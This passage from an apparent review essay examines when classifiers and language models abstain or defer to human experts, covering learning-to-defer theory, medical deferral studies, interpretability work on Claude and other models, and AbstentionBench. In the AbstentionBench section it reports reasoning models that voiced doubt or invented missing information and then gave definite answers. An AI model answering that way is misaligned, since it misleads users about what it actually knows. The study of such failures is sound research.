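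The classifiers also lack the persistence and conditions that the held-judgment view requires, because neither design records which cases are unanswered. Schuster mentions that an abstention can prompt people to collect better information, but those people have to remember the case. The clinic could instead store each unanswered question in a database, with the reason for the abstention and a date for review. This would be just as easy with an attached classifier as with a merged one.

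## Deferral to a human or another model

When the clinic's classifier abstains, a dermatologist has to assess the photograph instead. Chow's rule assigns every referral the same loss, 0.2 in the running example, however well the dermatologist diagnoses that kind of lesion. Learning-to-defer methods replace this fixed loss with an estimate of how well a particular human or model will do on each case.

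### The deferral rule

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) defined learning to defer, in which a model either answers or passes the case to a decision-maker outside its control, who may have information the model lacks. In one of their examples, a model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. If it deferred based only on its own confidence, it would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, it may be better for the model to answer. Madras and colleagues proved that the older approach, with a fixed penalty for every rejection, is the special case in which the decision-maker has the same loss on every case.

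The best rule takes only a few lines to derive. Let *p* be the probability that the model's best answer is right, and *e* the probability that the expert will be right on this case, given what the system can see. Let *c* be the cost of asking, on a scale where a wrong answer costs 1. The expected losses are then

answering: 1 − *p*

deferring: (1 − *e*) + *c*

The system should defer when the expert's chance of being right, minus the fee for asking, exceeds its own (*e* − *c* > *p*), because deferring then has the lower expected loss. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved the version without a fee and noted that a fee is easy to add. If some mistakes are worse than others, the system should compare expected losses instead of chances of being right.

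Suppose that asking the dermatologist carries a penalty of 0.02, and that the clinic has two photographs to assess. The first shows a lesion without pigment, which the model has a 0.7 chance of getting right and the dermatologist has a 0.6 chance. The second shows an ordinary mole, on which the model has a 0.9 chance of being right and the dermatologist, who can examine the patient, has a 0.97 chance.

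| Case | Model's chance | Expert's chance | Loss from answering | Loss from deferring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion without pigment | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.42 | keep |
| Ordinary mole | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.05 | defer |

No single cutoff on the model's own confidence can keep the case at 0.7 and defer the one at 0.9, because any cutoff low enough to keep the first also keeps the second. Making both of these correct choices gives a total expected loss of 0.35, compared with 0.40 for keeping both cases and 0.47 for deferring both. The clinic's usual cutoff of 0.8 gives the highest loss, 0.52, because it defers the first case and keeps the second.

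This rules out the simplest form of the cutoff view, in which one number separates the cases a system should answer from the rest. But each decision still needs only a comparison of probabilities and costs. We can describe *e* − *c* as a threshold that varies from case to case, and the clinic can estimate it from the dermatologist's record before seeing what the system does. The example doesn't support the independence claim either, because the loss from not answering is 0.42 in one case and 0.05 in the other. The model's own confidence leaves out another probability, the dermatologist's chance of being right.

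The same arithmetic applies when one language model defers to another. If further steps have no cost, the junior model's threshold in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* is the rule above, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's threshold is the same rule with an expert who never makes a mistake. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines a more general deferral cost, with an adjustable weight on the expert's error and a separate term for the computation needed to run the expert.

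### Training a system to defer

The obvious goal for training is to minimise the whole system's mistakes, which are the model's errors on the cases it keeps plus the expert's errors on the cases it hands over. This total is hard to minimise directly because engineers train neural networks by making many small adjustments, each in the direction that lowers the loss. The number of mistakes jumps when a decision changes, but a small adjustment usually changes no decisions and leaves the number the same, so engineers can't use it to tell which direction is better.

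Engineers therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smoother quantity that stands in for the true one. A surrogate is *consistent* if the system that minimises it, out of all possible systems, makes the same decisions as the best rule. Mozannar and Sontag found a consistent surrogate for deferral with any number of labels. Their classifier has one extra output, "defer", and divides a total score of 1 among the labels and this output. For each training case, the loss is

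−log(score of the true label) − log(score of "defer")

but the second term counts only if the expert got that case right. A high score for "defer" therefore lowers the loss only on cases that the expert can handle.

At the minimum, each label's score is its probability divided by 1 + *e*, and the score of "defer" is *e* divided by 1 + *e*. Since every score has the same divisor, "defer" gets the highest score exactly when *e* is greater than the probability of the best label. For the ordinary mole, the scores are 0.46 for "benign", 0.05 for "malignant" and 0.49 for "defer", so the system defers. For the lesion without pigment, the scores are 0.44 for the more likely label, 0.19 for the other and 0.38 for "defer", so it answers. Schuster would call this a merged system because deferring is one of its learned outputs, but the system learns to compare probabilities.

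Consistency is a weaker guarantee than it seems, because it concerns the best of all possible systems, while engineers have to choose from a limited class. According to *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026), Mozannar and colleagues showed in 2023 that earlier consistent surrogates can fail to find a good linear classifier and deferral rule, even when some linear pair makes no mistakes. They proposed a surrogate that avoids this failure for many classes of model. By 2025, researchers had surrogates that were consistent and also avoided this failure for systems that can choose among several experts.

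Engineers also have to decide whether to train the classifier and the deferral rule together. In *two-stage* training, they finish the classifier, then fit a rule for when to use it. In *joint* training, they fit both at once, so the classifier can specialise in cases that the expert handles badly. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate the difference with a classifier too simple to handle two groups of cases.

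Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose 60 of every 100 lesions have pigment and 40 do not. A small classifier can learn only one kind well, getting 95% of that kind right and half of the other. The dermatologist gets every pigmented lesion right and half of the others. A classifier trained alone should learn the pigmented lesions, because it then gets 77 right instead of 68. If the clinic brings in the dermatologist after training, its best option is to send her the pigmented lesions, for a total of 80 right. Joint training would have the classifier learn the lesions without pigment, where it gets 38 right, and leave the 60 pigmented ones to the dermatologist, for a total of 98.

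### Several experts, changing experts and busy experts

When several experts are available, the system calculates the expected loss from asking each one, adds that expert's fee, and compares the totals with the expected loss from answering the question itself. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) provides surrogate losses for training the classifier and the deferral rule together. It also proves guarantees for the limited class of models that engineers use, not just for the best possible system.

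Staff also join, leave and return. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses this for systems that learn as they work. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) add that an expert can be worth asking even if their answer is wrong. If a forecaster's temperatures are always exactly two degrees too high, subtracting two gives the correct temperature.

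Montreuil and colleagues' system chooses an expert, fixes a formula for correcting the expert's answer, then pays for the answer and applies the formula. It keeps a separate correction for each expert, to reuse if that expert returns, and a shared one that helps with new experts. A good expert looks bad while the correction is still poor. If the system stopped consulting that expert at that point, it would never learn the right correction, so it favours experts whose corrected answers might still turn out to be good.

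The researchers tested the system on four streams of data, including temperature records from Melbourne and weather data from Jena. Its average loss, counting both errors and fees, was between 1.7% and 7.3% lower than that of the best of seven methods that use experts' answers unchanged. In the Jena test, raising the fee fiftyfold cut how often the system asked for help from 96% of cases to 0.1%. The system still decides whether to ask based on expected losses, but the expert's chance of being right is no longer a good measure of the answer's value.

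Experts may also be too busy to help at once. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) modelled a language model that can queue questions for human experts, who always answer correctly but take time. Each queued question adds a waiting penalty, so the cutoff for deferring falls as the queue grows. In their main experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per question for each round of waiting, and the experts could complete a review in 35% of rounds.

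If the experts replied immediately, the system should defer whenever its answer had less than a 0.75 chance of being right. With the slower experts, the paper's formula gives a cutoff of at most about 0.69. The system may therefore send an answer for review when the queue is short but give the same answer, with the same confidence, directly to a user when the queue is long. This breaks the assumption in Chow's proof that cases are separate, but the length of the queue and the penalty for waiting fully explain the difference.

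The system also has to estimate how reliable its own answers are, and it learns whether an answer was right only if it defers. A few lucky results can make its estimate for one type of answer too high, so it stops deferring those answers and gets no feedback to correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by using a conservative estimate of accuracy until it has more evidence.

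The deferral rule was tested on stored answers from small Qwen models, with confidence measured as the share of 20 generated answers that agreed. On MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, answers on which all 20 attempts agreed were right only 79% of the time for one model and 68% for a smaller one. A system that treated agreement as the true probability of being right had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning method. So the deferral rule works well only if the probabilities it uses are accurate, including the model's estimate of its own accuracy.

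### Simulated gains in medical imaging

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023), Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues tested deferral on a large scale with a system called CoDoC. Regulations and commercial restrictions often prevent hospitals from changing a diagnostic model, which rules out joint training. CoDoC therefore leaves the model unchanged and uses only its confidence score.

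CoDoC uses past cases with known diagnoses and recorded clinical opinions to estimate how often the model and the clinicians are each right at a given model score. It defers to the clinicians in the range of scores where they do better. That range can fall anywhere, not only where the model is least sure.

On mammograms from 25,856 women in England, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the standard procedure, in which two readers examine each case and a third may settle disagreements. It detected as many cancers and reduced the average number of human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. It also deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the model produced more false positives than the human reader did, although CoDoC had no information about their age.

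For tuberculosis, the researchers combined radiologists with five commercial AI systems, using chest X-rays from Bangladesh. CoDoC reduced false positives by 5 to 15% for three of the systems but did not improve on the two strongest. To find out whether a better rule would have helped, the researchers allowed up to ten separate ranges for deferral and fitted them directly to the test cases, which is normally avoided because it inflates performance, but there was still almost no gain. The score evidently couldn't identify the cases on which a radiologist would do better than these two systems, though a rule that also used the X-ray might.

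*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a similar system for liver disease. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, and the model was better at diagnosing early fibrosis. Combining the two reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7 to 92.0%.

CoDoC's gains come from simulations, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical settings as hypothetical. The researchers took clinicians' past opinions and calculated what would have happened if CoDoC had chosen when to use them. The calculation assumes that clinicians would give the same opinions if they knew a machine had passed them the case.

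### How people respond to a handover

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this assumption with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. They asked 198 people recruited online whether each of 80 photographs contained an animal. The participants didn't know that a model had deferred on all 80. Each photograph came with a message that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, both, or neither.

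People were right 61.9% of the time when they saw only the message about deferral, compared with 58.4% when they saw neither that message nor the model's prediction. The researchers suggest that the message made people expect a hard photograph and concentrate more. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy overall, from 60.2% to 57.8%. On photographs that the model had got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

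A later trial with medical staff, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), found a less welcome effect. In it, 259 clinicians treated patients in written cases based on real hospital records. The patients had trouble breathing because of pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. Each clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, some clinicians saw every AI prediction, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to do harm.

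The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. They withheld all the wrong ones and enough correct ones to make up about 11% of the total, to imitate an imperfect deferral system. The results below concern only the conditions for which the deferral system would withhold a prediction.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
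| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Clinicians had to confirm beforehand that they understood a deferral was not an opinion about the patient. Some may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent, or paid more attention to the conditions for which they could see a prediction. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools at work and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test this difference properly.

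Bondi and colleagues either showed or withheld the model's only prediction, whereas Jabbour and colleagues left clinicians with predictions for some conditions and not others. This may help explain why deferral improved accuracy in one study and not the other. In both studies, the handover affected the value of *e* in the deferral rule. Suppose clinicians are right about a group of cases 62% of the time when working alone, but 55% of the time after a deferral message. A model with a 60% chance of being right should keep those cases, even if asking clinicians takes no time or money, but a developer who had measured only the 62% would have the model hand them over. Developers can avoid this mistake by measuring how well people do after a deferral. They need to measure more than overall accuracy, because a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

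### After the handover

In Madras and colleagues' original framework, once the model defers on a case, the decision-maker's answer becomes the output of the whole system. The model has no further part in the case, and the rule does not require it to keep a record that it deferred. In other methods, the system does more after it defers.

| Method | What the expert's reply does | What the system keeps |
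|---|---|---|
| Madras and colleagues | settles the case | nothing about the case |
| Saketos and colleagues | settles the case and shows whether the model was right | the length of the queue and estimates of its own accuracy |
| Montreuil and colleagues | contributes to the model's final prediction | corrections learned from past replies |
| Joshi and colleagues | determines one step of treatment | the patient's current state and the time |

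*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) describes a method that lets the model take a case back after deferring to a clinician. The clinician chooses the treatment for one time step, and then the system decides again who should choose. At each step, it compares deferring now with deferring one step later, taking into account the deferrals that may follow. It defers if the probability that deferring now is better, minus a penalty for using the clinician's time, exceeds a safety threshold.

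Considering later outcomes can change the decision to defer. Suppose a patient would be equally well tomorrow whether the model or a clinician treated her today. Her chance of recovery would be 0.85 after the clinician's treatment but 0.7 after the model's, even if a clinician took over tomorrow. If using a day of the clinician's time carries a penalty of 0.05, a rule that considers only tomorrow's outcome would leave the model in charge. Joshi and colleagues' method would favour deferring today, because 0.85 − 0.05 is greater than 0.7.

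This is deferral as a policy, and it allows control to pass back and forth without either the clinician or the model keeping the case for long. The decision depends on the patient's state and the time, so a clinician's involvement yesterday affects today's decision only if the state records it. That could cause trouble if the clinician had begun a week-long treatment plan and the model took over on the second day. Designers could add the plan to the state so that the earlier handover affects later decisions, but the system would still choose by comparing expected outcomes.

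Handovers can also fail because nobody answers the question. Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts eventually answer everything in the queue, but a referred patient may never get an appointment. For the ordinary mole, the dermatologist had a 0.97 chance of being right. If one referral in ten is never answered, the patient's chance of getting a right answer falls to about 0.87. The model's own chance of being right is 0.9, so it should keep the case if getting no answer is as bad as getting a wrong one.

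Now suppose the clinic keeps each referral open, checks after a month whether the patient has had her appointment, and so recovers nine in ten of the lost referrals. The chance of a right answer rises to about 0.96. After the 0.02 fee for asking, deferring is again the better choice if the check costs less than about 0.04. Probabilities and costs are enough to show that the check is worthwhile, but the clinic can do it only if a person or system still has a record of the open question a month later.

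## How language models decide to abstain

A chatbot that replies "I don't know" often has no separate rule for when to abstain. The same network that produces its answers also produces that reply, and researchers have to experiment on the network to find out why. If the cutoff view describes such models, they should internally estimate their chance of being right and abstain when that estimate falls below some level.

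### GPT-4o's implied threshold

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues looked for this pattern in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). They ran a four-phase experiment using 1,000 SimpleQA questions, which they converted to multiple choice with four options, one of them correct. The main results are for GPT-4o.

In phase 1, GPT-4o had to pick one of the four answers and got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded the probability it gave its chosen answer. They used another 1,000 questions to rescale these probabilities to roughly match how often the answers were right. Because the model couldn't abstain in this phase, its confidence couldn't already reflect a decision to abstain.

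Phase 2 added abstention as a fifth option. GPT-4o chose it on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. An extra 10 points of phase 1 confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 points. The researchers fitted a curve to these results and found that GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%, which they call its implicit threshold.

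GPT-4o's threshold for abstaining is very soft. On the fitted curve, it would still abstain about 27% of the time at 97% confidence, and still answer about 27% of the time at 57%. The halfway point of 77%, where it would abstain half the time, is also uncertain, because the coefficients for confidence alone in the paper's supplement put that point at about 56%.

Confidence was by far the best predictor of abstention, but on its own it gave a pseudo-R² of only 0.106. This statistic is 0 if a predictor does no better than assuming the same abstention rate for every question, and 1 if it predicts every abstention with certainty. Adding all the other predictors raised it to only 0.139, though pseudo-R² is usually lower than ordinary R². Measurement error may account for some of the unexplained variation. GPT-4o's top choice among the four answers changed on 18% of the questions when the fifth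 option appeared, so its phase 1 confidence was sometimes out of date. The rest of the variation must come from chance or unmeasured influences.

The prompt also makes the 77% hard to interpret. It falsely warned that some questions might have no correct answer, and told the model to choose option 5 unless it saw a clearly correct answer. GPT-4o may have been following this advice rather than a standard of its own. With the same prompt, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, had an implied threshold of about 38%. A cutoff explains little if researchers can infer it only from the abstentions it is meant to explain. Phase 2 stated no penalties that would have let them predict either figure.

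### Pushing confidence up and down

Phase 3 tested whether confidence causes abstention. The researchers changed a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They used Gemma because GPT-4o's activations aren't public. They took 25 questions on which Gemma's best answer was far more probable than the abstention option, and 25 on which it was only slightly more probable. They subtracted the second group's average activations from the first group's to get a "high confidence" direction. They then added or subtracted multiples of this direction while Gemma processed 500 other questions.

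Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions without intervention. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The accuracy of its answers was 59.2% under the low-confidence push and only slightly lower, 53.7%, under the high-confidence push. If Gemma kept the answers it gave under the low-confidence push, the additional answers were right about 51% of the time, so many of the questions it had left unanswered were not much harder for it than the rest.

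The push could have worked by changing Gemma's confidence, its policy (how likely it was to abstain at a given level of confidence), or both. A statistical analysis attributed 67.1% of the effect to confidence and 26.2% to policy. It also found a direct effect, through neither route, that was larger than the effect through policy. The three effects add up to more than the total, so the percentages are not shares of it.

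The 67.1% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the analysis explains abstention by a quantity that almost defines it. Kumaran and colleagues measured the change in confidence as the rise in the probability of the best answer minus the rise in the probability of abstaining. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained whenever abstaining was more probable than the best answer.

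The direction has a similar problem, since the researchers chose the two groups of questions partly by how probable abstention was. Adding the direction may simply have pushed Gemma away from option 5. The researchers derived it from phase 2 because such directions usually come from the setting where they will be used. A direction from phase 1, which had no fifth option, would have tested more cleanly whether confidence drives abstention.

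### Stated thresholds and stated confidence

In phase 4, the prompt instructed the model to answer only if it was more than *T*% confident, and otherwise to choose option 5. *T* ranged from 0 to 100. Option 5 now meant asking an all-knowing model for advice, so strictly speaking this phase tested deferral rather than abstention. GPT-4o chose option 5 more often as *T* rose, and its phase 1 confidence affected that choice about as much as the stated threshold did.

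This is better evidence for a cutoff than phase 2, because the researchers set the threshold in advance. But GPT-4o didn't apply it accurately. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a *T* of only about 46, which is far too cautious. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested with confidence targets answered too readily. Gemma hardly responded to the wording used for GPT-4o, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention. That is a reasonable way to study how abstention works once it occurs, but it can't show how reliably Gemma follows a cutoff.

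The researchers also showed each model its phase 1 answer and asked it to rate the answer in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities did. But in all four models tested, the ratings helped predict abstention even when the analysis already included the probabilities. Gemma's activations just before it answered contained information about both measures, and Kumaran and colleagues conclude that each measure captures part of a richer internal signal.

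This is consistent with the cutoff view, since the model may be comparing a threshold with an internal estimate that neither measure fully captures. But on that view, the estimate is of the chance of being right, and Gemma's activations distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones only slightly better than guessing (a score of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance). So the signal that guides its abstention seems only loosely connected to being right.

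### An extra option

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* that some abstention has little to do with uncertainty. They gave three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, logic problems that asked whether a conclusion was true or false given some statements. Every problem had a definite answer. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points.

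Offering an unrelated word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", instead of "Unknown" had almost the same effect. One model wrote that it would "go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty". When the researchers removed the extra option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had abstained on, compared with 50% for guessing. In 40.6% of the cases where a model had answered "Unknown", a separate program that read its written reasoning found that the reasoning supported the correct label.

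The researchers also examined versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, layer by layer. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. The extra option raised the score for "Unknown" mainly in the later layers, and most in the version trained to follow instructions. In the Gemma 4 family, larger instruction-trained models abstained less, so the problem may be smaller in the biggest models.

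The 66% doesn't establish Ling and colleagues' conclusion that the models could answer but abstained anyway. At the clinic's cutoff of 0.8, for example, a system should abstain when its chance of being right is 66%. The models' abstentions were also fairly well chosen, since about 91% of the answers they gave when the extra option was available were right. GPT-4o's choices in phase 2 were much poorer by this measure. It was right on 69% of the questions it answered, and it had probably been right on about 60% of the others when it had to answer them.

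Comparing two of the paper's datasets gives stronger evidence against the cutoff view. Without an "Unknown" option, GPT-5.4-nano got 61.9% of one set of true-or-false problems right and 50.6% of LogiQA, a set of four-option reasoning questions. With that option, it chose "Unknown" on 69.4% of the first set but only 5.6% of the second. If the model's confidence was even roughly calibrated on both sets, a single cutoff couldn't have produced this pattern, because the model abstained far more on the set where it was more accurate.

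One explanation is that models that chose "Unknown" may have been answering that the question could not be settled, rather than abstaining. Both collections of logic problems originally included some whose statements left the conclusion undecided, and for those "Unknown" is the correct label. When asked why they had chosen it, the models attributed it to the problem rather than their own ability at least 94.6% of the time, which fits this explanation. The researchers treat this as a failure of self-knowledge, but it could equally be a mistake in logic. Either way, how often a model picks such an option is a poor measure of its uncertainty.

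### A default that familiar names switch off

The studies described so far mostly infer a mechanism from what models choose. Anthropic traced part of the mechanism in one of its own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in work published in its Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2025. The researchers broke the model's activations into features and mapped how these features affect one another. A feature is a pattern that tends to be active when the text involves a particular concept.

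Anthropic researchers asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays. Claude apologised and said it had no record of such a sports figure. Features linked to sport favoured naming a sport, but "can't answer" features outweighed them. These "can't answer" features seem to be active by default when a user asks a question. When asked about Michael Jordan, Claude said "Basketball" because features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features. In its summary of the research, Anthropic calls it counter-intuitive that Claude declines by default.

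The researchers then activated the known-answer features during the Batkin question, and Claude named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features during the Jordan question, Claude sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified".

Claude can fail to abstain when it recognises a name but doesn't know the fact it is asked for. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper he didn't write. Some of the features for familiar people and known answers were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, a less familiar researcher, it said it couldn't confidently name a paper.

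Familiarity is a sensible guide to whether a model knows something, but it isn't the probability that a particular answer is right. The Karpathy case is the kind of error to expect when a mechanism uses familiarity in place of that probability. The evidence comes from a few prompts, though, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Activating the unfamiliar-name features during the Jordan question was not enough to make Claude decline. The researchers accept that they have found only part of the mechanism.

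### Early commitment and late abstention

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (September 2026) studied more models and questions in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions from three benchmarks, including reading passages that lacked the necessary facts. Before the model wrote anything, they compared its score for the likeliest first word of an answer with its score for the likeliest first word of an abstention, such as "Unsure". In 97.6% of cases, the difference, which they call the commit-abstain margin, correctly predicted whether the model would answer.

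The margin was usually higher for answerable questions, so the models had information about which questions they could answer. But the margin still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, and the models abstained on 32% of the answerable ones.

To find where the margin comes from, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component of the network and trained the gates to widen the gap between the two kinds of question. They then pressed all the gates open or shut. In the median model, the gates on about 5% of the components resisted. Among these components, the ones that promote answering tend to come early in the network and the ones that promote abstaining tend to come late. Even when a model eventually abstained, the push towards answering kept growing through about the first 80% of the layers.

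Moderately strengthening the late components cut false answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised false abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Strengthening them a thousandfold still left many false answers. Nguyen and colleagues infer that models give these false answers because the signal to abstain comes too late and is too weak to reverse an earlier commitment to answer.

Removing the components labelled as favouring answering made the models answer more often, which complicates this account. The labels partly explain this result, because the method assigns them by whether a component distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions, not by whether it pushes towards answering overall. Removing these components also made the margin a much worse guide to which questions were answerable, so they seem to carry much of the information about what the model can answer, as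 well as some of the push to answer.

In Anthropic's account, the model declines by default unless recognition overrides this, whereas in this one it leans towards answering early on and needs a later correction. The two studies used different models and methods, so both may be right. Both describe influences for and against answering, and the model answers when the margin in favour is above zero. This works like a cutoff, but the margin is not a probability of being right. The researchers also built a small program that reads the relevant components and estimates whether a question is answerable. Applying a cutoff to that estimate gave the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than using the margin. The models therefore contained useful information that they did not use when choosing whether to answer.

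### Unanswerable questions and reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* measures how often such failures occur. Its 20 datasets include questions that have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on opinion, have gone out of date or omit something essential. One question asks how much medicine to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without giving her weight. The benchmark's main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains.

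The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall, and models that answered more questions correctly weren't reliably better at abstaining.

Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. The researchers found that recall was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary models they were built from. Recall fell even on mathematics problems with essential information removed, although such training is meant to improve mathematical ability. Giving one of the reasoning models more room to reason raised its accuracy on answerable problems but left its abstention unchanged or made it worse. In its written reasoning, it often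 expressed doubt or invented the missing information, then gave a definite answer.

A likely cause is that this kind of training, like right-or-wrong grading, rewards correct final answers but not abstention. Checkpoints from Tülu 3, an openly documented training project, fit this explanation. Abstention improved in most scenarios in the early stages of training, then worsened when reinforcement learning began to reward verifiably correct answers.

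Later work suggests that the damage depends on the starting point and the prompt. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with no instruction training and trained it on mathematics. Its recall on AbstentionBench fell from 59.5% to 49.9% when the prompt explicitly encouraged abstention, but rose from 38.7% to 45.2% with an ordinary prompt. So the training made this model less responsive to instructions to abstain, but not less likely to abstain without them.

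Li and colleagues also added a stage before the mathematics training, in which the model learned to judge which of two pieces of reasoning was more trustworthy. This raised its score under the ordinary prompt from 60.8 to 66.4, on a measure that penalises both missed and unnecessary abstentions. The comparisons didn't teach the model when to say "I don't know", so it seems a model can abstain better simply by getting better at spotting bad reasoning.

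### Results for newer models

The models in the original AbstentionBench tests are now old. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran parts of the benchmark on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3. The table gives the models' recall on three datasets, as listed by Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results (*Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP*, *Abstention on AbstentionBench FreshQA* and *Abstention on AbstentionBench QAQA*).

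| Questions that call for abstention | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems made unanswerable (UMWP) | 67.9% | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| Questions whose answers have changed (FreshQA) | 35.7% | 73.2% | 19.6% |
| Questions with doubtful assumptions (QAQA) | 59.3% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

All three models still answered about a third of the mathematics problems that had no answer, and each model did best on a different dataset. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 53 to 56 unanswerable questions per dataset, so most of the differences are too small to be reliable. The large differences on FreshQA may reflect how recent each model's training data was, because AbstentionBench counts a question as unanswerable if its answer changed after the models' training data ended. Gemini 3 abstained least on this dataset and also had the highest accuracy on the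 questions it should answer. If its training data were more recent, it may have known some of the new answers and been right not to abstain.

Pan and colleagues' main contribution is a training method in which the model attempts each question eight times, and the fewer answers it gets right, the more strongly it is encouraged to abstain. A common alternative scores answers during training the way Anthropic's "net score" does, with a fixed cutoff of 0.5. The new method did better than this fixed scheme on only 17 of 31 datasets, and the researchers trained each model only once.

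Trained abstention is also hard to compare with a simple cutoff when the two answer different numbers of questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore sets a cutoff on a confidence score to match the share of questions each trained model answers, then compares error rates.

### From a mechanism to a judgment

Phase 4 is the best evidence that a language model can use something like a cutoff, because GPT-4o responded both to its own confidence and to a threshold set by someone else. But a cutoff on the probability of being right can't easily explain several other findings. Claude relied on whether it recognised a name, GPT-5.4-nano abstained more on the problems it was better at, and reasoning models gave definite answers after expressing doubt. These findings fit a mechanism for abstaining that is partly separate from the model's estimate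 of whether it is right. Researchers can strengthen or weaken parts of that mechanism without changing the question.

A separate mechanism supports the independence claim only as a description of these models. As a claim about rational abstention, independence requires a good reason to respond differently when the probabilities and losses are the same, and neither a familiar name nor an option called "Cerulean" is such a reason. The dog's missing weight is a good reason to abstain, but it also makes any particular dose unlikely to be right, so a cutoff on accurate probabilities would lead the model to abstain there too.

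Raleigh's account requires a belief that one can't yet tell what the answer is, and requires this belief to help cause the abstention. Claude's "can't answer" features are the closest thing to that belief in these studies, and they help cause the abstention. However, they are active by default, before Claude has weighed anything, and also when it corrects a user's mistaken premise, so they don't clearly represent a view about the evidence.

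None of the experiments shows persistence, because each question came in a fresh prompt. When Ling and colleagues gave the models the same problems three more times, the models chose "Unknown" every time on 66.1% of those they had abstained on before. This shows that the models are consistent, as a classifier is when it abstains twice on the same photograph, but nothing about the first abstention carried over to the later ones.

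The "can't answer" features also have something like an exit condition, since recognising a name switches them off. But that happens while the model processes a single prompt. Suppose a user tells Claude in a later message that Michael Batkin plays tennis, then repeats the question. Claude could answer from the new message alone, whether or not it had abstained before. For the first abstention to count as a held judgment, it would have to affect how Claude used the new information.

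## Escalation and open questions in longer tasks

Longer tasks can show whether an abstention lasts, because information arrives in pieces, the context changes, and the system can search for an answer or ask someone. A system that keeps a question open should wait for the missing information, stay uncertain when only the wording around the question changes, and answer once something settles it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language models often answer too soon or lose track of what they don't know.

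### Answering before the request is complete

People rarely put everything a chatbot needs into their first message. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated this by giving 15 language models instructions for six kinds of task, either all in one message or spread over several. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions were spread out. Models that made a mistake early in a conversation tended not to recover.

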